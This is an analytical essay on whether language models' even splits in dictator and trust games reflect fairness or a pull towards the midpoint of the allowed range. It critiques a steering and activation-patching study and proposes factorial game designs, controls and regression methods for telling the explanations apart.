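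The dictionary in this study had 64 features for every number in the list, or about 8.4 million across all the layers. To find the ones related to giving, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous prompt, and measured how much each feature contributed to the difference. They repeated this with eight variations, including pots of $20, $70 and $128 and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". A feature qualified only if it was active in every variation and always contributed in the same direction. They kept the 2,048 qualifying features with the largest contributions.

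Changing the size of the pot was a useful precaution because a feature that represented only the number 50 would be little help when half the pot was $10 or $64. But in every variation the recipient got one dollar for each dollar given, so none could distinguish the midpoint from the transfer that equalized payoffs.

In every variation, the question was how much the other player would get, so a selfish answer was always a small number. A feature that only made small numbers more likely could therefore be mistaken for one that represented selfishness. Asking how much the model would keep would distinguish the two, because a selfish answer would then be a large number.

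### Features for "half" and "middle"

To interpret the features, the researchers matched the ten tokens each one made most likely against keyword lists. The list for fairness contained "fair", "equal" and "share", but also "half", "middle" and "50". One of the paper's examples of a fairness feature promotes "middle", "central" and the Czech for "middle". That feature would fit a default to the centre at least as well as a concern for fairness, so the number of "fairness" features is no evidence against such a default.

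The paper offers a different reason to think that fairness isn't automatic. It borrows psychology's distinction between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The researchers labelled a feature "System 1" if it was more active on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, and "System 2" if it was more active on tasks such as solving maths problems. Most of the fairness features were System 2, and the paper suggests that fairness may depend on more deliberate processing.

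The classification is weak evidence of deliberation, because maths problems often involve halves and equal shares. One of the sample questions asks how much fabric a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much white fiber". A feature for "half" would be active on such a question whether or not the model deliberated when it divided money. The model also couldn't reason in writing in the dictator game, because the researchers took its answer from the first token.

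### Swapping features between prompts

The features could still have been by-products of the decision, with no effect on the gift. To rule this out, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. They ran the generous prompt but gave the chosen features the values they had under the selfish prompt. They kept the wording and everything else they could the same, so any change in the gift came from the features.

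| Features replaced under the generous prompt | Average gift | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% | 18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 together (655) | 30.3% | 18.8 |
| System 2 only (328) | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| System 1 only (327) | 48.1% | 1.0 |

Replacing all 2,048 features closed about 69% of the gap between the generous and selfish prompts. Replacing a random set of 327 features that belonged to neither system lowered the gift by only about half a point. Swapping in the opposite direction gave similar results. This is good evidence that the features help to produce the gift.

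The researchers conclude that System 2 features influence the answer more directly than System 1 features. That is probably right, but the reason may be the features' location more than deliberation. The System 2 features are more common in layers 21 to 26, closer to the output, while the System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 21. If only the earlier features change, later layers can still draw on the rest of the generous run. Changing both groups together also had a larger effect (18.8 points) than the sum of their separate effects (11.3), so the System 1 features seem to matter more than their one-point effect alone suggests.

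Features related to strategy, which included both the fairness and self-interest keywords, had a large effect on the gift, while features related to emotions, with keywords such as "guilt" and "happy", had almost none. Separating the features for "middle" and "half" from those for "fair" and "equity" and swapping each group on its own would be more informative, although groups that small might have little effect.

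### Steering the model towards generosity

The researchers also built a steering vector from the differences in the features between the generous and selfish prompts. It works like the control vectors in the Federal Reserve study. Under the neutral prompt, adding the vector concentrated the gifts at half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

This result fits a default to the centre but isn't independent evidence for one. The vector came from contrasting a prompt under which Llama gave 49% with one under which it gave 22%. Adding the vector should therefore push Llama towards half, whatever the reason it gave about half under the generous prompt.

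Games with multiplied gifts should be more revealing, and the researchers applied the same vector to dictator games in which the recipient received 25 cents or $4 for each dollar given. Payoffs are equal when the giver transfers $80 in the first game and $20 in the second. The paper shows the unsteered gifts only as smoothed curves, without averages, so they can't be compared precisely with those amounts. The smoothing also makes it hard to tell a peak at exactly $50 from one nearby.

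The paper reports that positive steering made the model more generous at both multipliers and that negative steering made it more selfish. The direction of these changes can't show whether the vector represents an even split of the endowment or a preference for equal payoffs, because both explanations predict an increase from a low starting point. They differ in where the increase should stop. If the vector represents a preference for equal payoffs, gifts should settle near the amount that equalizes payoffs at each multiplier, but if it represents an even split, they should settle near $50 in both games.

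Missing both equal-payoff transfers wouldn't prove that Llama was indifferent to equality either. The same model failed to calculate the final amounts correctly in 43% of Ma's games, which had no multiplier. The prompts for the multiplied games were also rather confusing, because they told the model to "divide $100" and then said the other player would get $4x, which could be as much as $400.

### A low investment in the trust game

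The trust game gives more useful numbers. The model started with $100 and chose how much to send to another player, who would receive three times that amount and might return some of it. Llama sent an average of 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering.

The permitted answers again ran from 0 to 100, so a model that always chose the midpoint, or always halved its endowment, would have sent $50. The 16.4% is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has no universal habit of doing either. But it may still have a narrower habit of splitting a sum evenly when asked to "divide" it, as in the dictator prompt. The trust prompt asked how much to "send", which doesn't invite an even split.

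Simple concern for the other player doesn't explain the difference between the games very well. Each dollar given was worth three times as much to the other player in the trust game, and some of it might come back, yet Llama gave much less. It may have treated the transfer as a risky investment. A preference for equal payoffs fits the low figure better, because a player who expected nothing back would equalise the payoffs by sending $25.

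Positive steering, however, took the average well past $25. Sending $43.20 leaves the sender with $56.80 and gives the other player $129.60. The payoffs would be equal only if the other player returned $36.40. The amount sent may reflect an expected return of about that size, but the steering may also have increased Llama's trust in the other player or pushed its answer towards half of the $100. A version in which the other player couldn't return anything would rule out the first two explanations.

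### Why the placebo test is weak

The researchers tested whether the steering vector would change any number the model was about to write. They applied it to three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the ball's price is $2, but the correct one is $1. Steering barely changed the model's answers, and the researchers concluded that the vector doesn't have a general effect on numbers.

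The bat-and-ball test rules out an effect on every number, but not an effect on free choices within a range. The question has a correct answer and no stated minimum or maximum, so there is no midpoint for the vector to favour. A vector that changes the answer when two options are almost tied, as 15 and 17 were in Huang and Liu's experiment, might also have no effect when one option has a probability of 99%.

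In one slightly more helpful question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in eight days, and the model has to say when the patch covered half the lake. The correct answer is seven days, but the tempting one is four, half of eight. If the vector had strongly pushed the model to halve any number it saw, the answers should have shifted towards four.

The study also includes two tasks that would make better controls, although they served another purpose. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one. In the other, it divided $100 between money today and an investment that would pay out in a year. Both allowed any whole number from 0 to 100, and neither involved another person.

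The paper presents the results only as curves, but describes them as consistent with evidence that preferences in different areas of economic life are correlated. That description implies that steering changed these choices too. Generous people may also tend to be more patient or more willing to take risks, and a language model could have learned that association. Or the vector may affect any division of $100, in which case it isn't specific to generosity.

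Dividing time between two tasks would be a cleaner test. For example, a prompt could ask the model to divide 100 minutes between checking a report and tidying a folder, and to say how many minutes it would spend on the folder. There would be no other player, no correct answer and no obvious link with patience or risk. The tasks should differ in importance so that the model doesn't already choose 50.

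Suppose the model would normally spend 30 minutes on the folder and 70 on the report. A vector that represented only generosity should change neither number. If the vector moved answers towards the centre, the 30 should rise towards 50 when the prompt asks about the folder, and the 70 should fall towards 50 when it asks about the report. If the vector made larger numbers more likely, both should rise. This test needs only a new prompt, so the researchers could use their existing vector.

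### Changing the permitted range

Ma's experiment can help separate the midpoint from the equal-payoff transfer because it varied the range of allowed transfers. Both players began with $20, and the dictator received another $20. In one version the dictator could give up to $20, and in the other it could also take up to $20 from the recipient. A $10 gift left both players with $30 in either version, but the midpoint of the range was $10 in the first and $0 in the second.

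A midpoint agent would always give $10 in the first version and nothing in the second, while a dictator who wanted equal payoffs would give $10 in both. Llama's behaviour was in between. Its odds of giving anything were about 2.9 times higher when it could only give, so the range affected its choice but didn't determine it. As with List's human participants, the option to take may also have changed what seemed like an acceptable choice.

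Llama never took money in any of the games that Ma kept, possibly in part because of how Ma selected them. When the dictator takes money, working out the final amounts involves negative numbers, so the model may have failed the arithmetic check more often in those games.

Ma also altered the model's internal state, with less success than the researchers who used sparse autoencoders. The main intervention tried to strengthen or weaken the effect of playing a woman instead of a man. It used the part of the internal difference between the two that pointed from giving nothing towards giving half. Ma tried 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, with 1,000 games for each. Gender had a statistically significant effect in 320 of them, but that effect was almost unrelated to the strength or direction of the intervention.

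This result may be due to the design, because Ma seems to have added the same push to every game in a given combination, whichever gender the model was playing. That should change the average gift, but there is little reason to expect it to change the difference between men and women. The failure to control the gender effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the same kind of push could control giving itself.

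## How to test for a default to the centre

The ordinary dictator game can't separate the explanations, because the midpoint of the permitted range, half of the endowment and the transfer that equalises payoffs are all the same amount. Changing the permitted range, the recipient's starting money and the multiplier makes each explanation predict a different transfer. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test with a set of prompts, but nobody seems to have published one that varies all three features independently.

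### Three games with different answers

Suppose the dictator starts with *E* dollars and the recipient with *R*. The dictator may give any whole-dollar amount from 0 to *C*, and the recipient gets *m* dollars for each dollar given. The numbers to compare are:

- the midpoint of the permitted range, *C*/2
- half of the endowment, *E*/2
- the equal-payoff transfer, (*E* − *R*) / (1 + *m*)

The last of these comes from setting the two final amounts equal, so that *E* − *g* = *R* + *mg*.

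The next table works through three games. In the head-start game, the recipient already has $20. In the tripling game, each dollar given becomes $3, and in the shrinking game it becomes 50 cents.

| | Head-start game | Tripling game | Shrinking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (*E*) | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Recipient's starting money (*R*) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gift allowed (*C*) | 60 | 80 | 50 |
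| Multiplier (*m*) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Midpoint** | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| **Half of the endowment** | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| **Equal-payoff transfer** | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| **Self-interested gift** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gift that maximises the total** | Any | 80 | 0 |

Giving half in the head-start game leaves the recipient with $70 and the dictator with $50, which is more than equality requires. A model that always chooses 40 would look like an equaliser in two of the games and a midpoint agent in the other, so no single game is enough to test for a default to the centre.

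An inequality-averse dictator equalises the payoffs only if β exceeds 1/(1 + *m*), as in the earlier games with multipliers. This threshold is 0.5 in the head-start game, 0.25 in the tripling game and 0.67 in the shrinking game, so a dictator who gives nothing in the shrinking game may still dislike being ahead fairly strongly. The shrinking game is still useful because a preference for equal payoffs would raise the gift from half the money to 40, while self-interest would lower it to 0. In the tripling game, both motives would lower the gift from 50, so a move towards 25 could reflect either.

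The prompt should state the range of allowed answers without suggesting one. The prompt for multiplied gifts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* is a good starting point, but its instruction to "divide $100" invites an even split, and it gives no minimum or maximum. For the head-start game, a plainer prompt would state that the model has $100 and another person has $20, that the model may send any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $60, and that the other person receives one dollar for each dollar sent.

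### Estimating the weights

A regression can estimate how closely a model's gifts follow each of the three numbers:

gift = a + w₁ · C/2 + w₂ · E/2 + w₃ · (E − R)/(1 + m)

A model that always chooses the midpoint has a *w*₁ of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a model that always equalises the payoffs has a *w*₃ of 1. The constant *a* captures any number the model favours regardless of the settings.

In the ordinary game all three predictors equal *E*/2, and the equation reduces to:

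gift = a + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) · E/2

The data then determine only the sum of the weights. A model that always gives half has a sum of 1, but that weight could belong to any one of the three predictors or be spread across them. Collecting more answers or using larger pots wouldn't separate the weights. Cook and colleagues' fitted parameters had a similar weakness, since they also came from a single payoff structure.

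The three games in the table are just enough to calculate three weights if *a* is zero, but they leave no data to check whether the equation is right. For example, the altruist who scores outcomes with logarithms and weights both payoffs equally gives *E*/2 − *R*/(2*m*), or 40, 50 and 30 in the three games. Solving for the weights gives 0.94 on the midpoint, 0.26 on half of the endowment and −0.04 on equal payoffs. The altruist ignores the permitted range, but these weights would make it look close to a midpoint agent.

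A factorial design, which uses every combination of a few settings, avoids this mistake. Combining endowments of $90 and $120, starting amounts of $0 and $30 for the recipient, maximum gifts of $64 and $88, and multipliers of 2 and 4 produces 16 games. The midpoint is $32 or $44, half of the endowment is $45 or $60, and the equal-payoff transfer ranges from $12 to $40. These three amounts differ from one another in every game. Each maximum gift appears equally often with every combination of the other settings, so a model that ignores the maximum gets a midpoint weight of zero. The altruist's weights become 0, 0.94 and 0.12. An inequality-averse dictator with a β above one third equalises the payoffs in all 16 games.

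Changing the recipient's starting money helps to separate the altruist from a model that simply halves its endowment. When the recipient starts with $30 instead of nothing, the halving model gives the same amount. The altruist gives $7.50 less if the multiplier is 2 and $3.75 less if it is 4. A model that tries to give each person half of all the money but ignores the multiplier gives $15 less.

The shrinking game is worth adding as a seventeenth game. The other 16 all have multipliers above 1, so the transfer that equalises payoffs is always less than half of the endowment. In the shrinking game, it is more than half.

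### Mixed weights and misleading averages

Real models will probably put some weight on both the midpoint and equal payoffs. If each has a weight of 0.5, the average gift in the head-start game is 35. As with the partial pull in bargaining, that average could come from a model that gives 35 every time or from one that gives 30 half the time and 40 the other half.

When the weights add up to less than 1, the model has often given some selfish answers. For example, a model that equalises payoffs 60% of the time and otherwise gives nothing has a weight of 0.6 on equal payoffs and zero on the rest.

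A midpoint weight of 1 is the easiest result to misread, because a model that picks gifts at random, or gives the maximum half the time and nothing the other half, also averages *C*/2 in every game. A model that always maximises the total gives *C*, twice the midpoint, in all 16 games, so its weight is 2. Anyone running the test should therefore also report how many individual answers exactly match each prediction.

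Putting an artificial agent that always chooses the midpoint through the same analysis also helps. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with people in several games. In one, four players each decide how many of 20 points to put into a common pool in each of ten rounds. People contribute about half in the first round and about 15% in the last. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten percentage points of the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. A midpoint agent would contribute 10 points every time, so it too would be close to the human average in the first round but not in the last. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half on average in both rounds, so its initial agreement with people is no reason to think it shares their motives.

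### Controls

The test can also be run without a recipient, using the earlier task of dividing 100 minutes between a report and a folder, with at most 60 minutes for the folder. An answer of 30 or 50 then can't come from concern for another person. Models can favour the middle in tasks with nobody to be fair to. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models avoided the ends of the scale when giving clinical ratings. Showing them scored examples reduced the tendency but didn't remove it, and taking the clinical language out of the prompt made their ratings less accurate.

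When a choice affects nobody else, the analysis should leave out the terms for altruism and inequality, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does. If it instead gave a nonexistent recipient a payoff of zero, a model that kept more for itself would appear to be increasing inequality.

One test is to list the permitted gifts in the prompt and leave out those around the midpoint, while keeping the same minimum and maximum. In the head-start game, the list might skip everything from 25 to 35. A model that gives 40 to equalise payoffs has no reason to change its answer. A model that was giving 30 has to choose another amount, and 24 or 36 would suggest that it is still choosing the option closest to the middle. The dictator game in *Sparks of Rationality* does this by accident, since six of its eleven pots are odd numbers of dollars and can't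 be split evenly in whole dollars. But with a $7 pot and one-for-one gifts, half the pot, the midpoint and the equal-payoff transfer are all $3.50, so all three are unavailable. Removing an option is more informative in games where these amounts differ.

If the tripling game asked the model how much to keep rather than how much to give, the permitted answers would run from 20 to 100 instead of from 0 to 80. The midpoint would be 60, which still means a gift of 40, and the other predictions also lead to the same gifts as before. A consistent model should change its number but not the division. If it writes 40 both times, it gives away $40 in one version and $60 in the other, which suggests that it favours the number itself. This control can't distinguish a default to the midpoint from a preference for equal payoffs, but it can reveal favourite numbers and a general preference for small ones.

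*Rewording the prompt.* Einwiller and colleagues wrote their ten versions of the dictator game by hand because they doubted that a language model would produce neutral variations. Their caution seems reasonable, since small changes to a prompt can change the answer. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' apparent moral preferences. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, listing two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

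Rewordings for the dictator test should change only the presentation. If a new version also makes the recipient poorer or the gift more admirable, a different answer may be sensible. Bin Tareaf found that changes in presentation alone had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a selfish persona or moral language, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

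*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) presented a game about contributions to a common pool as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated at a high rate, and o1-mini still contributed much less. The paper attributes this to the models' strategic calculations, but a fixed rule of thumb would also have produced the same behaviour in the new story. The retold version was also run only once.

Researchers can check for bad arithmetic by asking the model which transfer would make the payoffs equal. They should ask this in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one would hint that equality is the goal. Reporting the results both with and without the games where the model gets the arithmetic wrong is better than discarding those games, because a model may find the arithmetic harder for some gifts than for others. This may have happened in Ma's games with an option to take money.

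*Answers with and without reasoning.* A model that defaults to half only because it can't calculate before answering should move towards the equal-payoff transfer when it can reason first. But reasoning can also make models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern and suggests that the generosity comes from training on human approval and the greed from reasoning techniques. The shrinking game can distinguish the two effects, because calculating equal payoffs raises the gift from 30 to 40, while self-interest lowers it.

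Researchers also need to check that models in the "no reasoning" condition don't reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) limited how many tokens models could spend on reasoning and counted how many they used. With a limit of zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 used none, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 and a Qwen3 reasoning model averaged 1,074. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily increase the reasoning either. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens whether the limit was 4,096 or 8,192.

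### Recognising a textbook game

Language models are trained on many texts about dictator and ultimatum games, so they may repeat the usual answer instead of working one out. Bin Tareaf tested for this with an ultimatum game in which two players divided 100 points and a responder who refused the offer got 40 points instead of the usual zero. A responder trying to earn the most points should then reject any offer below 40.

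Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 put its threshold there, and it was the only one of the twelve models that its developer had trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it more. People often reject offers below about a third in the ordinary game, so Qwen3-32B may have been repeating what it had learned about human behaviour. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. These are all fairly small models, and Bin Tareaf switched off optional reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so newer or larger models may do better.

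The choice of offers also mattered. When the models received offers from copies of themselves, seven of the nine never received one between 30 and 40, the only range in which recall and calculation lead to different answers. Bin Tareaf had to add a fixed schedule of offers to get a useful result. The dictator test likewise needs choices where a default to the centre and a preference for equality lead to different answers, and an ordinary game with one-for-one gifts doesn't provide them.

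Unusual numbers alone don't rule out recall, because a model can apply a learned rule such as "people give half" to any endowment. A researcher can ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it recognises the game. To test whether recognition matters, the researcher can also compare a prompt that names the dictator game with one that tells an unfamiliar story with the same payoffs. The story should keep the relationship between the two people the same, which Cook and colleagues' stories about landlords and currency traders did not.

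### Repeated answers

Asking a model the same question 100 times is not equivalent to asking 100 people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base their sample size on the number of distinct prompt conditions, because answers from one model are not independent observations. Treating them as independent makes chance differences look significant.

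The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) · r

Here *n* is the number of answers to each prompt and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts to measure flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

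The problem could be much worse in dictator games, because some models give the same answer almost every time. If ten wordings each have ten answers, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 9.1 and the 100 answers carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 300 identical even splits at one of the stakes Polachek and colleagues tested, which amount to little more than one observation of how it responds to that prompt.

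It isn't obvious whether different wordings should count as independent either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For the dictator test, a simple solution is to run the regression separately for each of ten wordings, using the average answer in each game. The spread of the ten midpoint weights then shows how much the conclusion depends on the phrasing. With ten answers per wording in each of 16 games, this takes 1,600 calls to each model. For open-weight models, calculating the exact answer probabilities, as Ansari does, would make the repetitions unnecessary, at least when the model answers without reasoning.

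These tests cover only one model, so results for ten wordings may generalise to an eleventh, but they don't show how another company's model will behave. With so many games and controls, some comparisons will also look significant by chance, so researchers should decide in advance which comparison their conclusion will depend on.

### Separating preferences from imperfect choice

Regression weights combine what a model prefers with how reliably it acts on that preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, tries to estimate the two separately. It starts with a formula for the value of an outcome, which (apart from a constant that sets the scale) is:

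U = M · [(1 − A) · X + A · Y] − Q · |X − Y| + V · Z

*X* is the model's payoff, *Y* is the other player's and *Z* is an environmental benefit. *M* is the weight on money, *A* is the share of that weight given to the other player's payoff, *Q* is the weight on the payoff gap and *V* is the weight on the environment. A negative *Q* means that the model's choices favour inequality.

The second part of the method turns these values into choices. Options with higher values are more likely to be chosen, and a precision parameter controls how much more likely. The method also allows for a tendency to repeat the last action, occasional lapses in which every option is equally likely, and a failure to think beyond the current round. *M*, *V* and the size of *Q* must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving the precision would predict the same choices.

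The researchers tested three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games about shared resources and risks. The other player followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so the models didn't have to guess its moves. Each game had 500 scenarios. One player could start up to 30 tokens ahead, and equal earnings could be worth twice as much to one player as to the other, so selfish, altruistic and equality-seeking players would often choose different actions.

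When the models had no instructions about what to value, the estimated weight on the payoff gap was close to zero for all three, both in the games and in 15 separate tests of preferences. That counts against strong inequality aversion. In the tests, the models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave almost all the weight to their own.

The researchers also checked whether the method could recover preferences they had given the models. Among models told to care only about reducing inequality, the average estimate of *Q* from the games was 0.98, close to the intended 1. Intermediate preferences were harder to tell apart, as intended weights of one third and one half on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The dictator test could use a similar check. A model told to equalise the final amounts should have an equal-payoff weight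 near 1, and a model told to choose the middle of the range should have a midpoint weight near 1. If these weights are not near 1, there is little point in interpreting the weights of a model without such instructions.

The method includes no pull towards the middle, which is an important gap for studying a default to the centre. The models chose from 0 to 10 tokens out of 10 in every round, so the midpoint was always half of the endowment. If a model chose 5 out of habit, the method would have to attribute that choice to something else. Lapses fit poorly because they spread choices over all the options. A tendency to repeat could account for a string of 5s but not for the first one, so the estimated preferences or low precision would have to account for the rest. The near-zero weights on the payoff gap suggest that such a habit did not show up as inequality aversion here, though it might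 with other models.

The researchers acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making together may not separate them uniquely. They used only one description of each game, so they couldn't test whether different wording would change the estimates.

Adding the missing pull is straightforward. In the dictator test, the score that determines the probability of each gift *g* could be:

score = precision · U(g) − k · |g − C/2| − h · |g − E/2|

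The number *k* measures the pull towards the midpoint and *h* the pull towards half of the endowment. Since the 16 games vary the permitted range separately from the payoffs, a model that follows the range will have a high *k* whatever its preferences are. A researcher could then fit the formula to all the answers from 12 of the games and use it to predict the answers from the other four. The October paper also keeps all the answers to a scenario together when it splits its data. If leaving out *U* makes the predictions no worse, the habits are enough to explain the gifts without attributing a preference to the model.

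### Interpreting the results

The next table assumes that the model can calculate the equal-payoff transfer when asked, except in the row that covers failure to do so.

| Pattern of gifts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Exactly *C*/2 in most answers, with or without a recipient | Picking the middle of the range |
| Exactly *E*/2 at every multiplier, with or without a recipient | A habit of halving |
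| Exactly *E*/2 at every multiplier, but only with a recipient | A learned norm of even sharing |
| (*E* − *R*)/(1 + *m*), including in the shrinking game | Inequality aversion, or a learned rule of equalising payoffs |
| (*E* − *R*)/(1 + *m*) when the multiplier is above 1, but nothing in the shrinking game | Weaker inequality aversion |
| Close to *E*/2, but lower when the recipient starts with money, especially at low multipliers | Altruism with logarithmic payoffs |
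| The maximum when the multiplier is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1 | Concern for the total payoff |
| Nothing in any game | Self-interest, or a memorised textbook answer |
| *C*/2 on average, but widely scattered | Random or inconsistent choice |
| The same number whether the model states what to give or what to keep | A favourite number, or a misread question |
| Half when the prompt names the game, but not when an unfamiliar story hides it | Recall of published experiments |
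| Half, with a wrong answer about the equal-payoff transfer | Undecided until the model can do the calculation |

Only the version without a recipient can distinguish a norm of even sharing from a habit of halving, because both predict the same choices in all the other games. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes the human norm as a loss of satisfaction from giving less than people expect, which is larger for people more inclined to follow rules. In a simple model of this norm, the dictator loses one dollar for each dollar given and *f* dollars' worth of satisfaction for each dollar by which the gift falls short of half. If *f* is above 1, the dictator gives exactly half, whatever the multiplier, because the multiplier isn't part of the calculation.

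Another test is to change the recipient. A model that follows a norm of sharing can vary its gifts according to how the recipient has behaved, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but a model that merely halves numbers should give every recipient the same amount.
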